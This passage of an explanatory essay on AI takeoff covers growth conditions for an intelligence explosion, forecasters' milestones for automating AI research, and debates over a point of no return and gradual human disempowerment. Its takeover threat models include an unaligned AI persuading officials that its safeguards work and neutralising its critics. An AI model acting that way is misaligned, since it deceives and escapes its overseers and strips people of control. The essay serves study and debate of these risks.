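Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' finding. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for different methods.

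These replies show only that the loop could keep going on fixed hardware. The interviews record guesses about conditions that nobody has worked under, and a 900-fold increase in thinking is far outside past experience. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour and computing power replace each other, but their results were inconclusive. Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software-only explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect several factors of ten. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that could narrow this disagreement, in which companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress.

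### Feedback between sectors

The objection would be much weaker if AI could also increase the supply of chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study this possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Their model, as Cunningham describes it, is a network of research sectors in which an advance in one speeds up research in others. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. The model also includes an economic loop, where higher output pays for more investment and that investment raises output further.

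Sectors can meet the growth condition together even if none meets it alone. Suppose that doubling the level of software raises the absolute rate of software improvement by a factor of 2^0.8, and that the same is true of chips. In isolation, each sector's percentage growth rate would fall, because the exponent is below 1. Now suppose that doubling either technology also raises the rate of improvement in the other by a factor of 2^0.3. If both double together, each improves 2^1.1 times as fast, which is more than double, so their percentage growth rates rise. In a larger network, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these exponents exceeds 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the network as a whole amplifies its own growth.

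This makes an explosion more likely than the software equation alone suggests, but probably slower, because chip factories take years to build. The economic loop doesn't depend on AI doing research. If better AI earns enough money to buy the chips needed to make still better AI, growth can accelerate while the algorithms stay the same. This is the loop of earnings and data centres that Altman described. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it is already running within individual AI companies, though that doesn't show it is strong enough to accelerate.

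### Whether the crossover and the growth condition are the same line

The crossover and the growth condition are different lines, and AI could pass either one first. The crossover depends on how much of the work AI does, while the growth condition depends on how much each advance helps with the next. Good treated them as one in his 1965 argument. Cunningham and colleagues separate full automation from what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

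If AI passes the crossover while d is negative, it does nearly all the research, but each doubling takes longer than the last. That would be a late stage without an intelligence explosion. The estimates of r imply a roughly 40 percent chance of this on fixed hardware, even after full automation.

The growth condition could also be met first, because it requires only that progress would speed up if the number of people doing the work stayed the same. Partial automation might be enough for that, so an explosion could begin in the middle stage, while people still do much of the work.

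Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated how close AI companies are to this point. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points, so acceleration doesn't yet sustain itself by this measure.

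The gap between 9 and 15 percent is uncertain. The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which would mean the loop was already sustaining itself. On the other hand, they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent a point. But they also believe the gain per point has been rising. The calculation is reasonable evidence that AI companies had not clearly passed the growth condition by September 2026, but it can't show how far away they were.

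Passing the growth condition might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which would produce spurts of growth. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already half as efficient as it could be, AI can double its efficiency once and then must find gains elsewhere. Progress would accelerate until the parts AI couldn't improve limited it. The crossover is likely to last longer, since a company has little reason to give research back to people just because progress has slowed.

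Acceleration also might not extend to everything AI does. AI might improve rapidly at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but slowly at tasks that need judgement or data from the physical world. The growth condition would then hold for AI research, while most of the economy might change little at first.

The crossover is the better line between the middle and late stages because it marks a lasting change in who does the work. The growth condition is more useful for judging how quickly AI might improve on either side of that line.

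Crossing either line does not by itself mean that people have lost control. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses the research to understand it, make it safe or check that it is legal, so their forecast describes what happens if people choose not to intervene. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might hold d close to zero by tightening the rules when progress seemed too fast and loosening them when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with restrictions during the Covid pandemic. AI would then do all the research while people still set its pace. Local opposition has already had some effect on the supply of chips, leading to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But blocking new data centres would do little to slow a software explosion on the chips that companies already have.

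## The view that stages are a series of milestones

The crossover marks the handover of AI research from people to machines with a single point, but AI takes over some research jobs long before others. Several forecasters therefore divide the handover into milestones based on what AI can do without people. Ajeya Cotra and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, have produced the most carefully defined series. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro describe the same change from inside Anthropic, a company going through it.

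### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra proposed six milestones in April 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She starts by asking how much a sector of the economy would produce if nobody could work in it. Farms would produce nothing, because combine harvesters can't run themselves, and no other major sector has ever been able to produce anything without people either.

A sector reaches *adequacy* once machines can keep it producing without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* once losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing all the people would. It reaches *supremacy* once output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy. Someone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar should let the computer play alone, because a human partner costs money and adds nothing.

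The losses from removing people and from removing machines needn't add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without machinery. Farm machinery still isn't adequate, because yields would fall to zero without people.

Suppose an AI company's staff would make 100 points of research progress a year without any AI. All the figures in this table are invented.

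| Year | Progress with people and AI | Progress with AI alone | Effect of removing people | Effect of removing AI | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | −100% | −50% | None |
| 2 | 300 | 15 | −95% | −67% | Adequacy |
| 3 | 500 | 150 | −70% | −80% | Parity |
| 4 | 1,000 | 800 | −20% | −90% | None |
| 5 | 3,000 | 3,300 | +10% | −97% | Supremacy |

The milestones are defined by what AI achieves alone. This is more than zero at adequacy, more than people achieve alone at parity, and more than people and AI achieve together at supremacy. In year 1, AI doubles the pace of research but has not reached adequacy. In year 3, the AIs matter more than the staff, but the company would still lose 70 percent of its progress if the staff left. In year 4, that loss would be less than 25 percent, which meets Cotra's older definition of full automation.

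Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which makes six. AI production covers everything physical that AI depends on, including chip factories, the machines inside them and power plants. She chose these two sectors because she expects them to set the pace for all the others.

When she wrote, Cotra thought research adequacy was very close and might already have happened. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year, because parity would give the field the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. The resulting AIs could probably learn physical skills from far less data than present systems need. The production milestones would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE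 tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt cites her median dates of early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. His own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, though his version of production parity also requires AI to be better than people at winning wars.

The gap between the median dates for two milestones is a poor guide to the time between the milestones themselves. If each of two steps has a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking ten, the median for each step is one year. But the chance that both take one year is only 36 percent, so the median time to finish both is 11 years. The two median dates are ten years apart, although the second step will probably take one year. For this reason, Greenblatt expects AI to go from research parity to outperforming top experts in every field in about 1.75 years, though his median dates for the two are 3.5 years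 apart. The time between Cotra's research parity and production parity may likewise be shorter than the gap between her dates.

### The AI Futures Project's series

The AI Futures Project divides the handover into stages by the AIs' level of skill. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) gave four milestones and estimated how much each would speed up AI research. They measured the speed-up as the number of weeks it would take without AI to make one week's worth of AI-assisted software progress, with the supply of chips held fixed. The group has since revised the definitions and added a fifth milestone.

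| Milestone | Current definition | Speed-up in the 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Does all of an AI company's coding as productively as its human coders would without AI | 5 (for a stricter version, the "superhuman coder") |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Also chooses and interprets experiments as well as a human staff who were all as skilled as the company's best researcher | 25 (for a stricter version) |
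| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the median one | 250 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | Not in the forecast |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional | 2,000 |

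The "margins" are differences in ability, measured in standard deviations. If the best researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is nine above it.

A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but research as a whole only five times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose and interpret them. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

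To turn the speed-ups into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take people working without AI or additional chips. Their median for getting from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher was 19 years. That work would take about nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. In their simulation, the pace rose gradually from 25 to 250 times, and the median dates for the two milestones were four months apart. They were very unsure of their estimates. For the step to superintelligence, their 80 percent range ran from 2.4 years of human work to a million years.

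In the 2025 forecast, a company with a superhuman coder could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it had researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best human coder. A SAR had to meet the same standard across a researcher's whole job. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder with the less demanding automated coder and dropped both factors of 30 from the definition of a SAR. It also separated coding from "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model calculates the speed-up as these two skills improve, instead of assigning a fixed speed-up to each milestone.

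These changes brought the series closer to Cotra's. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the automated coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, which is Cotra's parity applied only to coding.

The meaning of a SAR is less settled. In December the group wrote that a SAR would make all human researchers obsolete. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who now expect a SAR in 2027, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. This is a weaker condition. In the invented example, suppose the world's best team could make 300 points of progress a year without AI. The company's AIs would exceed that in year 4, when dismissing its human staff would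 still reduce its progress by 20 percent.

Unusually, the AI Futures Project uses its milestones to separate named stages. In its model, AI automates coding in stage 1 and research taste in stage 2, and stage 3 is the intelligence explosion. The same equations apply throughout, so the boundaries mark changes in what drives progress. Before the automated coder arrives, the main uncertainty is how fast coding ability will grow. Afterwards, better coding matters less and less, because the supply of chips for experiments limits progress, and taste determines how much a company learns from each experiment. In some simulations of stage 3, AI goes from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence in months, but in others progress slows until more chips arrive.

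### Prosaic and maximalist self-improvement

In issue 460 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) contrasted two forms of recursive self-improvement, "maximalist" and "prosaic". In the maximalist form, an AI autonomously designs its own successor. Cunningham quotes Clark's definition of the prosaic form as "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves".

The gains in prosaic self-improvement must compound. A company that doubles its productivity by giving its staff a better tool has made a single gain. Here the extra productivity must produce better AI, which raises productivity again. People may be involved at every step. The maximalist form is about what an AI can do by itself, but Clark's definition does not specify how fast or how well. An AI that took ten years to design a slightly better successor would qualify, though it would barely have reached Cotra's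 adequacy. Clark himself expects more than that. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he predicted in May that there was at least a 60 percent chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

Favaro and Clark describe the steps towards that point in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. They divide the company's history by how its staff worked. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code and documents themselves. From 2023 to 2025, they copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files, and by 2026 agents could run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last phase, "closing the loop", which they date "20XX?", agents would build and train new models themselves.

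Favaro and Clark compare the change to an employee's career. A junior employee fixes a fault that someone else has described, a more experienced one is given a goal and works out how to reach it, and the most senior decide which goals are worth pursuing. Claude, Anthropic's AI, has taken over much of the junior work and some of the mid-level work, but it is weakest at choosing goals. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

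An experiment from April 2026 shows how far the delegation had gone. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0 percent, the weak model's own performance, to 100 percent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23 percent in about a week. The agents scored 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

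Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A second Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to what the researcher did in 64 percent of cases. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

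Favaro and Clark consider the objection that the work people still do is the work that matters most. They reply that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind all current leading models, come years apart. Most progress, they say, comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct much more work than before. This reply supports the prosaic form of self-improvement, but the maximalist form needs AI to acquire the judgement that people still supply.

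They describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. They think the evidence points to this future, but they warn that speeding up one task moves the delay to another, as when human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. In the third, AI builds its own successors at a pace limited by computing power, and people mostly oversee and check the work.

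### Where the middle and late stages would fall

None of these writers divides a takeoff into a middle and a late stage. The last two columns below are an interpretation based on the working definition, which distinguishes the stages by how much people and AI each contribute to improving AI.

| Scheme | What each step measures | Could anyone observe it? | Start of the middle stage (interpretation) | Start of the late stage (interpretation) |
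|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Output lost when people or AIs are removed | Only by estimate, unless a company actually removes them | Before research adequacy | Between research parity and research supremacy |
| AI Futures Project | AI's skill compared with that of human coders, researchers and experts | Partly: coding speed is easier to measure than research taste | Before the automated coder | Around the SAR |
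| Clark | Growth in AI companies' productivity, then AI's ability to design a successor alone | Companies could see both in their own records, though the cause of a productivity gain may be unclear | The prosaic form | The maximalist form, if AI alone works nearly as fast as people and AI together |
| Anthropic | Which jobs people hand over to AI | Yes, within the company | The coding-agent or autonomous-agent phase | Closing the loop |

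Cotra and the AI Futures Project give no milestone for the start of the middle stage, because their milestones concern what AI can do without people. AI can greatly speed up research while it still needs people for some essential task, as in year 1 of the invented example.

Parity comes too early to mark the late stage. At that point AI contributes more than people do, but losing the people might still be a disaster for the company. Cotra's older threshold of a 25 percent loss fits the working definition better, though she has doubts about the number.

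Adequacy is the hardest of Cotra's milestones to observe. She points out that no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. In April 2026 she thought a research effort run entirely by AI would probably get stuck within weeks. But tens of thousands of agents producing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. Only a long and expensive experiment could show which would happen.

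Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had a similar problem with the automated coder. They had predicted its arrival from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would be enough to replace a coding staff. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up human coders, and expect the automated coder to arrive when the speed-up reaches about 20 times, though their full model puts the threshold at 32 times. A company can measure how close it is to either threshold.

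### Uneven abilities

Within a single sector, Cotra's milestones can't occur out of order, though two could arrive together. This holds even though AI can be far better than people at one part of a job and useless at another. AI must produce something alone before it can produce more than people do alone. As long as AI helps people at all, people and AI together produce more than people alone, so AI can't reach supremacy without having reached parity.

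Milestones in different sectors, however, have no necessary order. Robots might keep mines and chip factories running while AI research still depended on a few people's insights. AI might also never reach the production milestones. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could sustain and expand itself if everyone died. Cotra thinks AI could soon be able to do this, while Lee thinks it might never be. If Lee is right, AI could pass all three research milestones and still depend on people for its chips and electricity.

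The AI Futures Project's definitions fix part of the order of its milestones. Coding is part of AI research, so every SAR must also be an automated coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland still gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. The definitions also miss lopsided systems. An AI with brilliant research taste but poor coding skills would reach neither milestone, even if it greatly sped up research.

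Uneven abilities also cast doubt on the speed-ups. In the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a critic argues that if AI gives little help with 1 percent of the work, progress can be at most 100 times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. That is well below the takeoff forecast's speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 times. Someone replies that each milestone already takes the AI's weakest skill into account, so an AI that is slow at any essential part of coding isn't a superhuman coder, and the same applies to research. This answers the objection, but milestones defined this way are harder to reach. AI might become superb at nearly everything in AI research and then spend years just short of a SAR.

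The same problem affects forecasts that replace milestones with a percentage. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives late 2032 as the median date for AI to do more than 99 percent of AI research and development in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). A percentage lets forecasters track gradual change without deciding which skills matter. But research could be 99 percent automated without having reached adequacy, because if the last 1 percent is essential and only people can do it, removing them would still stop all progress.

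### Arbitrary thresholds

Greenblatt sets the threshold for full automation at a loss of about 5 percent, while Cotra chose 25 percent. The AI Futures Project makes similar choices in its definitions. For example, it counts an AI as top-expert-dominating if the AI could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation.

Adequacy, parity and supremacy avoid most of this problem because they depend on comparisons that don't require choosing a number. People still have to decide what the comparisons cover. For Greenblatt, the human researchers are everyone at the leading company who can program or has done machine-learning research. He also has the company go back to AI from 2020 rather than give up computers altogether. Different choices could give a different date for parity.

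It matters less that a threshold is arbitrary if AI is improving quickly when it gets there, though people would then also have less time to act on it. Greenblatt gives a 30 percent chance of research parity by the end of 2028 and about a 26 percent chance of full automation by then. A company at parity might still lose most of its progress without people, while a fully automated one would lose only 5 percent. The probabilities are nearly the same because he thinks AI could get from parity to full automation very quickly. If progress were slow, that might take a decade.

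### One company and the whole world

Cotra's older definition of full automation applies to the leading AI company, but her six milestones apply to whole sectors. The difference could be large, because a company that dismissed its researchers could still use ideas that people published elsewhere and buy chips that people designed. If everyone in the field stopped work, the AIs would have to manage without that help. The leading company could also pass a milestone while its competitors still relied heavily on their staff.

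One argument for defining milestones by a single company is that the leader's abilities are the best guide to how far AI could soon advance. Another is that software is easy to copy. Once one company has an AI that can do its research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, and others may build or steal something similar. But one company's milestone is a poor guide to how many organisations would have to agree before the world could slow down, which depends partly on whether one company has automated its research or ten have.

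A further problem is that supremacy measures only output. People who check an AI's work for safety usually slow it down, so removing them could raise output even if the AI still needed checking. A careful company might therefore reach supremacy earlier than a careless one with the same AI, because it had more overseers to remove. It would have reached the last research milestone while its staff could still stop the work.

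## The view that what counts is the loss of human influence

Milestones in AI research measure what AI can produce, not whether people could still stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the AI Futures Project's milestones, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020) that the point of no return matters more. He defined it as the day when people working to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. AI might not take political control of the world until years later.

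Kokotajlo wrote the essay because the subject kept coming up in conversations about careers. If AI visibly takes over in 2040 but nobody can prevent it after 2034, someone who finishes training in 2036 will be two years too late, even though the takeover is still four years away. Kokotajlo found the same idea in the work of Toby Ord, and quotes his advice to focus on the "time of action", meaning "the time when you can do something about it". Ord's example was climate change, where the effects are so delayed that the point of no return could pass long before the worst damage.

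### Three ways to lose influence early

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI that can plan and act for itself is still confined to an isolated computer system. Nobody knows how to align it, and competitors will soon have their own versions. There is too little time to convince them of the danger, so they will release an unaligned AI, and only another unaligned AI would be powerful enough to oppose it. Conquering the world might take years, but Kokotajlo considers the outcome settled before the conquest begins. The outcome is settled only if nobody can force the competitors to wait. A government that could close their data centres would still have influence, even if safety researchers had none.

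Another example involves no superhuman AI. Many weak, specialised systems spread through the economy and a slow takeoff begins. AI's abilities improve much faster than the methods for making it safe, but AI earns so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow it down or keep it out of positions of power. This is the weakest of the examples, because opposition to such limits can fade, as the growing support for a slowdown in September 2026 showed.

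Kokotajlo also imagines an AI that is good at little except persuasion. Powerful factions use it so effectively that public debate becomes tribal, and nobody can get governments or AI developers to take the risks seriously. Safety researchers might also fall out with each other or become worse at finding the truth. AI would still be contributing little to its own development, so people would have passed the point of no return in the early stage of a takeoff.

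### The case against dating a takeoff by world output

Two months later, Kokotajlo used this argument against Christiano's test in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities. But different abilities might cause them, after different delays, so there is no reason to expect them to happen at the same time. He compared predicting AI from economic growth to predicting the use of fossil fuels from the world's temperature.

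He gives several reasons why AI might gain political power before it speeds up the economy. The skills needed for politics or war might be easier to develop. An AI must also be cheaper than the workers it replaces to transform the economy, whereas a political faction could afford a single AI adviser that costs a million dollars a day to run. Speeding up the economy could also take longer, because it means designing products, building factories and displacing established companies, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

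Kokotajlo thinks an unaligned AI could win without conquering anything, by neutralising its opposition, which in 2020 he described as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. If the method used to make the AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to persuade the authorities that it had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying already.

Part of Kokotajlo's case is that there are many possible routes to a point of no return before growth accelerates. If there were five independent routes, each with a 15 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56 percent. These figures are invented, and his routes are far from independent. Several of them depend on AI becoming good at persuasion, so if it doesn't, they all fail. The true chance of at least one occurring could be much lower than in this example.

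Kokotajlo's historical evidence is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He concludes that people elsewhere had passed something like a point of no return before economic growth looked unusual, but he warns against relying heavily on the analogy. The analogy also fits a gradual loss of influence better than a single date, since he says only that resisting Europe would have been much harder in 1700 than in 1000 or 1500.

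Kokotajlo would judge the speed of a takeoff by conditions in the "crucial period" before the first potential point of no return. He counts a takeoff as slower if small failures give people a chance to learn, the leading AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several developers are close to the lead, and the world has already become strange.

Kokotajlo's definition and Christiano's can give opposite answers. Kokotajlo imagines a government that requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds an AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thought. The AI soon convinces officials that its safeguards are adequate, and people lose their influence. But the AI is too expensive to run for it to transform the economy quickly. Economic output therefore doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, so the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's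 definition.

One objection is that the point of no return can't be looked up the way economic output can. Kokotajlo replies that an imprecise definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one, and he suggests the stock-market value of the leading AI companies as a better indicator than output. Critics could also say that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous, so some extra growth should come before the point of no return. Kokotajlo answers that noticeably faster growth might require automating something like 30 percent of human tasks, and by then AI might have enough skills to bring about at least one point of no return. He offers no evidence for the 30 percent, and he accepts that growth might accelerate years before people lose their influence. His argument shows that output is an unreliable guide, but it can't show whether faster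 growth or the loss of influence comes first.

### Whether the loss has a date

The blogger Zack M. Davis criticized the 2020 essay in a review under the version on the forum LessWrong. Davis agrees that people have to act before an outcome happens in order to prevent it. But he objects that a point of no return "only makes sense relative to a class of interventions", and that Kokotajlo writes as if it were a fact about the world.

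Davis illustrates this with a falling ball and a net. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. If the net can stop at most 19.6 units, the last chance to catch the ball comes after two seconds. With a net twice as strong, it comes after four, if the ball hasn't landed by then. The time of the last chance depends on the strength of the net, so it makes no sense to work out that time first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

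Davis also argues that human influence probably declines continuously, and that someone pessimistic about AI should think most of it has already gone. Some was lost when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work to focus on alignment. Davis also counts the ancient Greeks' failure to discover natural selection. An AI takeover would happen on a definite day, but the loss of influence could only be dated approximately, and the date would depend on further assumptions. He thinks a single clear moment when everything went wrong would be surprising and would need an explanation.

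Kokotajlo had already conceded part of this at the end of his essay, where he says that control might disappear over several years and that the loss might have begun years ago. In reply to Davis, he agreed that the point of no return depends on who is trying to influence the outcome. He offered to add the words "As a clarifying toy model", though he did not think their absence had misled many readers. He measures the loss against the influence people have now, so for him the point of no return is when most of that influence is lost, even if people had far more in 1960.

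Measuring from the present answers the examples of Wiener and the Greeks, but it also means that the point of no return is always in the future, because nobody can already have lost most of the influence they have today. A claim that the world has passed that point makes sense only if the speaker names an earlier starting date.

In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that people can usefully speak of a point of no return even though the loss would be gradual, and there is unlikely to be one moment when somebody presses "Y/N" on Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. He thinks only death has no gradual version. He considers it unlikely but realistic that people could pass the point of no return during 2027, and he rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that would fail if events took longer.

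### A measure of influence

The dispute becomes clearer with a definition of influence:

influence = chance of a good outcome with the best effort from now on − chance of a good outcome with no effort from now on

If the chance of a good outcome is 60 percent with the best effort and 20 percent with none, people have 40 percentage points of influence. This measures influence at the moment when effort has to begin, which is Ord's time of action. Influence stays at 40 points only while a new effort would still have time to work.

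The "best effort" has to mean the best that people could realistically find and carry out. One of Davis's fellow commenters pointed out that if every physically possible effort counts, there is no point of no return, because somebody always "could" type the program for a safe superintelligence. But nobody knows what to type. In Davis's terms, the choice of which efforts count determines how strong a net people have.

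Low influence is also not always bad. If researchers solved the alignment problem completely, the chance of a good outcome might be 95 percent with further effort and 90 percent without it. Influence would be only five percentage points because little would remain to be done. At Kokotajlo's point of no return, influence falls because even the best effort would probably fail.

Two hypothetical paths both begin with people holding 40 points. On the first, they lose five points a year. On the second, they lose nothing for four years, then lose 35 points at a steady rate over three months and keep the remaining five.

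| Time from start | Steady loss | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 years | 30 | 40 |
| 4 years | 20 | 40 |
| 4 years 3 months | about 19 | 5 |
| 7 years | 5 | 5 |

One person might put the point of no return where half the influence has gone, and another where only five points remain. On the path of steady loss, their dates are year four and year seven, three years apart. On the path of sudden loss, their dates are about seven weeks and 13 weeks after the end of year four, less than six weeks apart, so their disagreement about the definition would hardly matter.

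Kokotajlo's essay uses both kinds of threshold. It describes the point of no return as the date when it is too late to change direction, and also as the date when people have significantly less influence than they used to. Mowshowitz defines it as the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome for practical purposes, which is close to Kokotajlo's first, stricter threshold. If people lose influence steadily, the two writers could agree about every event and still give dates years apart.

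The two paths also call for different plans. If the loss is steady, each year of delay means losing another five points, but someone who starts in year five can still do some good. If the loss is sudden, delay does no harm for four years and then nearly everything is lost, so the date works as a deadline. Davis is right that a date is only an approximation, but how good an approximation depends on the shape of the path, which we can't learn from a definition.

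Influence never rises on either path, but it could if people learn how to align AI, build institutions to control it or become more willing to act. Influence could therefore fall below half its starting value and later recover, in which case the earlier crossing would not have been a point of no return. A point of no return requires both a low level of influence and some reason why people couldn't regain it.

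### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest account of such a reason and of how people could lose their influence without any decisive event. They argue that many small improvements in AI could permanently deprive people of influence, with no sudden jump in ability and no AI plotting to take over, even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

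Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems need human work and thought to function, which restrains them even when nobody is trying to steer. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is the more important protection, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

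People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Pay for labour has been about 60 percent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up the shift to AI. In the simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

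The loss of influence might leave people rich at first. They could live on investments or state payments while AI made a growing share of economic decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The economy could grow quickly in both cases.

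Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed the people who held it would usually disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not need human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

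Governments depend on their citizens for taxes and staff. A state funded by oil revenue has less need to please its people, and the same might be true of a state funded by taxes from AI companies. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government can do to its citizens. Automated forces would remove that limit, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

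Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" because losses of economic and political power would reinforce each other, making it harder for a healthy system to correct a failing one. Voters who lost their jobs could demand that the state tax AI and share the money, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the resulting laws could make them richer still. People trying to recover their political power would already have lost the economic power that might have helped them do it.

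That is a plausible mechanism, but Kulveit and colleagues don't say when recovery becomes impossible. They list the location of any thresholds or tipping points as a question for research. They believe people can still intervene, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions or taxing AI revenue. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone might fall behind those that didn't.

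The main reply is that people would fight back. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. He points to psychological evidence that people try to restore a freedom they feel is under threat. He also expects countries to follow different paths. For example, the European Union's protections for workers might soften the loss of jobs, and China's government might control AI more tightly. Some paths might still end in disempowerment, but others would lead to a backlash, new restrictions or open conflict.

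Jedlička adds that the reaction could begin before the technology arrives. He uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. It might increase human influence if fear of AI led to effective laws, or reduce it if fear of falling behind led governments into an arms race.

His criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "Not necessarily", and predict that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who don't. The disagreement is about whether resistance would be stronger than competition. Jedlička's historical cases make a smooth, unopposed decline unlikely, but in most of them the people resisting still had labour that others needed. Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that AI would remove this source of power. Resistance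 is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still depend on people.

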